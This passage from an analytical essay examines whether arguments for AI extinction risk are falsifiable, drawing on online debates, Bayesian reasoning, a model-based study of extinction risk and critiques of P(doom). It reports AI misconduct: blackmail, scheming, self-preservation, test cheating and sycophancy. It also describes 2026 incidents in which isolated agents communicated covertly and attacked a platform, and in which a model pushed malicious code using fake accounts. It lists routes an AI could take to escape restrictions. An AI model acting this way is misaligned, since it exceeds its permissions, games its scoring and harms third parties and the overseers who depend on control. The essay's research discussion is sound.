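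Barnett made much the same point about chemistry. Chemists have strong evidence that reactions reach an equilibrium, but he had seen no compelling argument that AGI leads to one particular end state however people develop it, let alone one where everybody dies. He thought the chess comparison left out almost everything in dispute. It assumes that humans and AIs form two opposing sides, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the AI wants to win. It also leaves unclear whether winning means killing people or just ending up with more resources than they have. Stockfish illustrates the fifth step of MIRI's argument, that the more intelligent side wins, but the earlier steps have to establish that there is a contest.

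Another commenter brought up Leonardo da Vinci, who saw that birds could fly and guessed that people would too, centuries before anyone knew how. Barnett accepted this kind of reasoning for the claims that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but not for a probability of doom above 80 per cent, which the example does not support.

Surprises along the path can also weaken a prediction about the endpoint. In his debates with the economist Robin Hanson around 2008, Yudkowsky concentrated on the possibility that AI would improve itself in a rapid loop. Large progress from adding computing power came first. Ngo and Yudkowsky later discussed how Yudkowsky's arguments might still be correct about self-improvement. Ngo said the arguments had needed the unstated premise that nothing else would make them less relevant, and that the argument for extinction needs the same premise about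 goals. Yudkowsky agreed that such premises should be stated, but he didn't think one surprise was a reason to expect another in the particular place where it would save us.

### Falsifiable compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, said the worriers had made predictions. In *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* he listed several from about a decade earlier, including that AGI would come within our lifetimes, that it would be an agent rather than a tool, and that companies and nations would race to build it at the expense of safety. Another commenter pointed out that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had forecast AGI in the 1990s. 1a3orn agreed that the broad predictions weren't specific to MIRI, and added that many of MIRI's own claims looked false, such as its emphasis on clever algorithms over computing power. Kokotajlo replied that better algorithms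 had produced about half the progress.

Kokotajlo's more general argument starts from a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. Someone who says the dog will die also predicts that the fire will grow and the room will get hotter. These predictions can be used to refute someone who expects the fire to go out, but not someone who agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow be fine. That person can't refute the pessimist either. Kokotajlo concluded that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If both predict the same observations, they are equally unfalsifiable, and a critic who rejects one of them should admit to having found it less plausible from the start.

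Martin Randall, another commenter, answered with three theories: the sky is green, the sky is not green, and the sky could be either. Looking up would refute one of the first two, but nothing can refute the third, whatever it is compared with. Randall preferred to call theories with identical predictions "indistinguishable", and to keep "unfalsifiable" for a theory that allows everything.

Likelihood ratios can accommodate both men's arguments. If two theories give an observation the same probability, the ratio is 1 in either direction, which is Kokotajlo's symmetry. But a theory that allows every outcome has to divide its probability among them. If it gives a blue sky a 50 per cent chance and a rival gives it 100 per cent, a blue sky favours the rival by 2 to 1. Kokotajlo accepted this too, so the two men mostly disagree about the word.

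Unlike the third theory of the sky, MIRI's conclusion is falsifiable. A superintelligence built with today's methods that left people alive and in charge for a century would count heavily against it. But the conclusion is untestable in practice, because nobody can safely run the experiment, and people would be left to learn the result only if MIRI were wrong. Anyone left to judge Barnett's forecast of less than 20 per cent would therefore see a result in his favour. He has no better claim than MIRI to have passed a decisive test, though he also claims much less certainty.

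Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo replied that he considered his views similar to MIRI's but less extreme. If only one of two similar theories deserves the charge, then the charge depends partly on what predictions each theory's proponents have been willing to write down.

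### What counts as evidence of misalignment

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who comments as TurnTrout, used the same reasoning against MIRI's defenders. MIRI seemed to have grown more confident over the years. If events caused that, those events must have been more likely under its theory than under rival theories, and different events should have made MIRI less confident. The theory would then have been testable all along. If it made no predictions, nothing that happened could have supported it. One commenter objected that people also learn by thinking, as mathematicians do without new observations. Turner agreed, and said he had meant only empirical evidence.

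To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain AI is misaligned. Investigators test it and either catch it sabotaging their work or see no plotting.

| What the investigators see | Probability if misaligned | Probability if not | Chance of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plotting | 0.90 | 0.99 | 47.6% |
| Sabotage | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90.9% |

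The first result is 0.90 divided by the sum of 0.90 and 0.99. Sabotage changes the odds a great deal, but a quiet test barely does, because a misaligned AI would usually pass it too. There is a 94.5 per cent chance of a small fall and a 5.5 per cent chance of a large rise, so the average result is still 50 per cent. Ten quiet tests in a row would lower the chance of misalignment to about 28 per cent if the tests were independent, but they may not be, since an AI that can hide its aims once can probably do it again.

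Now suppose a defender of MIRI says that a misaligned AI would hide its aims so well that it too would pass with probability 0.99. A pass then wouldn't change the odds, but neither would catching sabotage, which now has probability 0.01 under both theories. The defender can explain away good behaviour completely only by giving up bad behaviour as evidence. Critics face the same constraint, because anyone reassured by a pass has to be alarmed by sabotage. Both sides also have to argue that the AI under test is similar enough to a future superintelligence for its behaviour to matter.

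### Could a model replace the experiment?

When an experiment is too dangerous, scientists often study a model instead. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, asked what a model would need in order to test the argument for extinction. Their hypothesis was that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, an AI told to maximise the number of smiling humans might do best by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. This version is weak because it assumes arbitrarily powerful optimisation, and the paper takes no position on whether that is achievable.

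An analogy shows their method. Alice has built a rocket and pointed it at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. They don't know enough physics to settle this with an accurate model, but they can rule out some bad ones. A model in which the Moon stands still can't be used to evaluate Bob's argument, however good it is in other respects. The model has to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the journey time. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a model that meets them might still lack something important, such as the Moon's diameter.

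Applied to AI, the same method gives five conditions:

- The designers must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate.
- Things people care about can't be basic building blocks. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" has assumed away the difficulty of specifying goals.
- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction. A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash doesn't qualify.
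- The AI must have at least one way around restrictions, such as using other agents, copying itself, tampering with its restraints, or exploiting something its designers didn't know.

The paper illustrates the last of these with a hypothetical robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot from its own parts, or rub out the chalk.

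A rigorous theoretical answer also requires experts to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for toy problems and some forms of poker, but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions. Each condition makes a model harder to solve. A model that doesn't reduce harm to a button has to represent the many physical changes that might amount to harm, and one that lets the AI copy itself or recruit others has many more strategies to check. Kovarik and colleagues don't prove that a solvable model can't satisfy every condition, but they think building one may be exceedingly difficult. Since experiments might also require building ever more powerful AI, extinction risk could be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not it is real.

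This helps neither MIRI nor its critics, because a danger that science can't detect looks the same as one that doesn't exist, and proving the hypothesis false would take an equally complicated model. The obstacle is narrower than the word "invisible" suggests. An environment that is too complex to solve can still be useful for experiments, and the paper allows that the problem might split into parts that simpler models can handle. Researchers don't need a model that includes extinction, for instance, to study whether training produces unintended goals.

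The lack of a test also doesn't settle what to do. One commenter in the 2023 thread argued that a person who claims a 90 per cent chance of doom has to justify it, but that serious uncertainty is enough to justify stopping AI development. Barnett disagreed, even though his own estimate allowed for a substantial risk. He expected AI to greatly reduce deaths and make the world much richer, and he thought a global pause would barely make AI safer.

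## The charge against a book and against P(doom) (2025 and 2026)

Yudkowsky and Soares put MIRI's case to the general public in September 2025 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence made with anything like current methods. The only way to refute the title is to build one and survive, so critics asked what the book's theory implies about existing AIs.

### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

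Barnett and colleagues want the book's predictions to follow from a theory that evidence from existing AI supports. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. But they argue that if the theory predicts nothing about AIs before superintelligence, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They found that the chapter making the main case for misalignment contains a long dialogue between two aliens and some stories about an invented AI company, but almost no empirical research.

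The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and aims to automate human work. They would lose business if governments adopted the shutdown MIRI wants, which is a reason to check their claims carefully. However, Barnett was already making the complaint in 2024, before the company existed.

They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events afterwards. By their account, the two men did not foresee language models or how easily developers would make such capable AI behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with both.

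Yudkowsky and Soares do explain why they give little weight to chatbots' politeness. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to the book, they call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Companies repeatedly train the models to sound friendly, they argue, so friendly talk reveals little about what drives the models. Barnett and colleagues reply that people could explain away anyone's good behaviour in this way. A coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be trying to poison the office, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

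The cookie analogy is weaker than it looks, because we already know that coworkers very rarely poison people. The essay's better argument is that millions of people use AIs every day in situations absent from training, yet rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. S.K., who answered the essay passage by passage on LessWrong, pointed out that no known AI could take over or live independently of people, so none would gain from trying. That is a fair defence, but it postpones this particular test until an AI might succeed.

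Some defenders think the demand for data is misguided. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that if a future technology logically implies a risk, it is silly to object that there is no empirical evidence. But a logical argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true, and the disputed premise, that training gives AIs goals nobody intended, is an empirical claim about what training does.

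The book supports this premise by analogy with natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. Barnett and colleagues object that selection can only adjust the genome, which holds nothing a person learns in life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network. They think gradient descent is more like human learning, where a child raised among people who consider lending at interest immoral will predictably come to agree. Another commenter on the Forum copy replied that developers can adjust those connections only through a simple scoring formula, which they choose largely by feel. Someone could be able to change every connection without knowing which changes would produce a particular motive.

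### Alien drives or human ones

The book's supplement lists six cases of bad behaviour:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
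- Chatbots fed users' delusions, in some cases to the point of suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts, and unlike what we would expect if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human (Hitler, for example, was a real person). They think a "human drives" theory fits the cases better, and add that such behaviour is rare.

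As stated, neither theory rules out much. People have murdered, cheated and flattered throughout history, so almost any misconduct is consistent with "human drives". Good behaviour is consistent with "alien drives" that usually coincide with helpfulness, and so is human-looking misbehaviour, because the models learned from human writing. Barnett and colleagues are right that the six cases don't establish alien drives, but their own explanation also came after the fact.

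Behaviour that no person would show is better evidence. The supplement mentions conversations between models that turn into gibberish, and bad prose by GPT-5 that other models praise. S.K. adds a tendency to dwell on spirals, which GPT-4o shared with some Claude models. Human motives don't easily explain these, but they are oddities of style and taste, very different from a goal that an AI would pursue against resistance. The contest would be fairer if each side wrote down, before the next model appears, which failures it expects and which it rules out.

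The dispute over whether an AI's preferences would be alien might not matter much. A commenter on the Forum copy called alien preferences a red herring, because one human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safe AI doesn't require human-like motives. On this view, alien motives are a problem in an AI that pursues long-term aims as hard as it can, but developers could instead aim for one that follows instructions safely.

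The six cases count against anyone who thought AIs would be easy to make nice. They do less to favour MIRI over other AI researchers, who had long known that trained systems exploit their scoring. Another commenter on the Forum copy cited a 1998 simulation in which researchers rewarded a program for cycling towards a target but didn't penalise it for cycling away, so it rode in circles. The flattering ChatGPT may be a similar case. S.K. blames a reward that was biased towards flattery. If so, Barnett and colleagues could point out that OpenAI got what it trained for, and MIRI could point out that this wasn't what OpenAI wanted.

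Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that lessons from current models may not carry over to superintelligence, for instance if AIs start to modify themselves. In that case, good behavior by current chatbots, however common, would not count against their theory. The six cases come from the same kind of model, so they would not support it either.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the two. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut off but can't take over the world, and they argue that AIs will pass through a similar middle range in which people can observe problems and correct them. They say this process made OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1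 and GPT-5, without a grand solution to alignment.

Gradual progress gives engineers more practice, but there will still be a first AI whose failure would be fatal. How much this practice helps depends on whether people notice the faults and whether the fixes keep working as AIs become more capable. S.K. cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its AIs step by step and still fails to notice when one becomes misaligned, because nobody can read its reasoning. A scenario can show that such a failure is possible, but not that it is likely. But researchers can check whether old fixes still work on each new generation of models.

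### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which some tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

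Three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, although METR states that the report mentions every important redaction. One commenter on the report's LessWrong post, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, argued that an investigation on those terms shouldn't be called independent.

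The incident supports two steps of MIRI's argument. The agents looked for ways around obstacles, and they pursued a passing score when OpenAI wanted an honest measure of their skill. But Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) among the most plausible future risks, so the attack also fits their view. It fits less well with their confidence in patching, because these models were newer than GPT-5, the last model in their list of improvements.

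Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Another commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that people had predicted this sort of behaviour long ago, but admitted that they had not accurately predicted the details themselves, such as agents recruiting others to the collective effort. The attack is evidence for the broad prediction over the view that AI would be obedient, but it gives very little reason to favour that prediction over the expectation of reward hacking.

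The second incident happened the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, during a hacking exercise for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

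*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

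This result matches the claim in the book's supplement that an AI can know what friendly behaviour is and still not behave that way. Yudkowsky and Soares had based the claim on chatbots that fed users' delusions, and the replay supported it in a very different setting. It is probably their best result of the year. However, it isn't evidence for alien drives over human ones, because people also do things they know to be wrong.

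None of these investigations found an AI with a drive to exterminate anyone. This is not a failed prediction for MIRI, which argues that extinction would be a side effect of an AI's other aims and doesn't predict hatred of people. But the AIs in these incidents were trying to complete tests, and the conclusion that AI would kill everyone still depends on an argument about far more capable systems.

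### A number without a settlement date

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and philosophy, published an essay against stating such probabilities, titled *Not Even Wrong* after Pauli's phrase. It gives Yudkowsky's P(doom) as roughly 95 to 100 per cent, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's as 10 to 20, the investor Marc Andreessen's as 0, and the average among surveyed AI researchers as about 14. The essay says we would worry about cardiologists who disagreed this widely about the same scans.

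The essay's model of a good probability is the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 he calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could repeat his sums, and the next year's records could show that he was wrong. P(doom) has no reference class, meaning a set of similar events to count, and no date for settling the forecast. A forecaster who gets it wrong also faces no penalty, unlike a bookmaker, who loses money by mispricing a race. A good record of forecasting elections doesn't help, because those are short-range questions with plenty of precedents.

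The essay then asks what outcome would show that a P(doom) of 30 per cent was wrong. Neither survival nor extinction would, because the estimate allows for both. The same is true of a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. A single outcome can refute only a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, so Andreessen's zero, which the essay calls a logical impossibility, is one of the few refutable numbers on its list. We can check a weather forecaster's probabilities over hundreds of days, but we can't do that with extinction.

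An outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. The essay claims that nothing could settle a disagreement between someone who puts P(doom) at 95 per cent and someone who puts it at 50. If both numbers referred to extinction by 2100, survival until then would favour the second person by 10 to 1 (0.50 to 0.05). That would be substantial evidence, but it would come too late to guide decisions about building superintelligence.

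Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, to be revised as evidence arrives, and that evidence needn't consist of earlier extinctions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* pointed out that scientists could work out what a giant projectile would do to a planet without having seen one hit. The commenter thought that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and geopolitics would similarly be enough for an ideal reasoner to reach an answer about AI, whatever its initial beliefs.

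The projectile example shows that an unprecedented event can have a well-founded probability. But physicists have a tested theory for calculating the damage from the projectile's speed and mass. *Not Even Wrong* objects that no such model connects the failure rates of today's alignment methods to the chance of extinction, and the Bayesian reply doesn't supply one. The wide spread of estimates suggests that real reasoners are far from the ideal.

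Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, attacked a different mistake, which was treating total uncertainty as a reason to expect safety. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the results of such a radical technology, and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander replied that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching, nobody would know what it was going to do, and that would not be reassuring. He also showed how easily people can pick a reference class that suits them. About a hundred major inventions have not wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0 per cent, but the risk looks close to 100 per cent if the reference class is more intelligent human species replacing their predecessors, which by his count has happened about a dozen times.

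Alexander's own estimate was 33 per cent. He added that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50 per cent probability. That rule has the same weakness he found in counting scenarios, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Extinction gets one half if the options are "extinction or not", and one third if they are "extinction, a lesser disaster or neither". His argument rules out treating ignorance as a reason for a low probability, but it doesn't establish which probability to use.

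*Not Even Wrong* avoids the fallacy, since it accepts that AI risk deserves attention. It recommends narrower claims that can fail a test, for example that a certain kind of training will produce deceptive behaviour, or that models which pass safety tests will behave differently when conditions change. Institutions can also act without a P(doom) by funding several approaches, setting thresholds for observable harm and choosing cheap, reversible measures first. The essay concedes that a funder can't work out from narrow findings how to divide money between AI and pandemics. Any division implies some judgement of how likely each danger is, and putting a number on that judgement at least lets others criticise it, provided nobody mistakes the number for a measurement.

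*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tested whether narrower questions could bring the two sides together. It recruited 22 people. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The two groups spent weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds, but neither group's views changed much. They expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about 1 of the 20 percentage points between them. The groups were much closer on a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, at 40 and 30 per cent, so a good part of their disagreement was about timing.

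Forecasters' track records haven't settled it either. In 2022 the institute ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks, and in 2025 it checked the short-range forecasts. It found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Both main groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, had given AI an average 2.3 per cent chance of Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025, and subject experts had given it 8.6 per cent.
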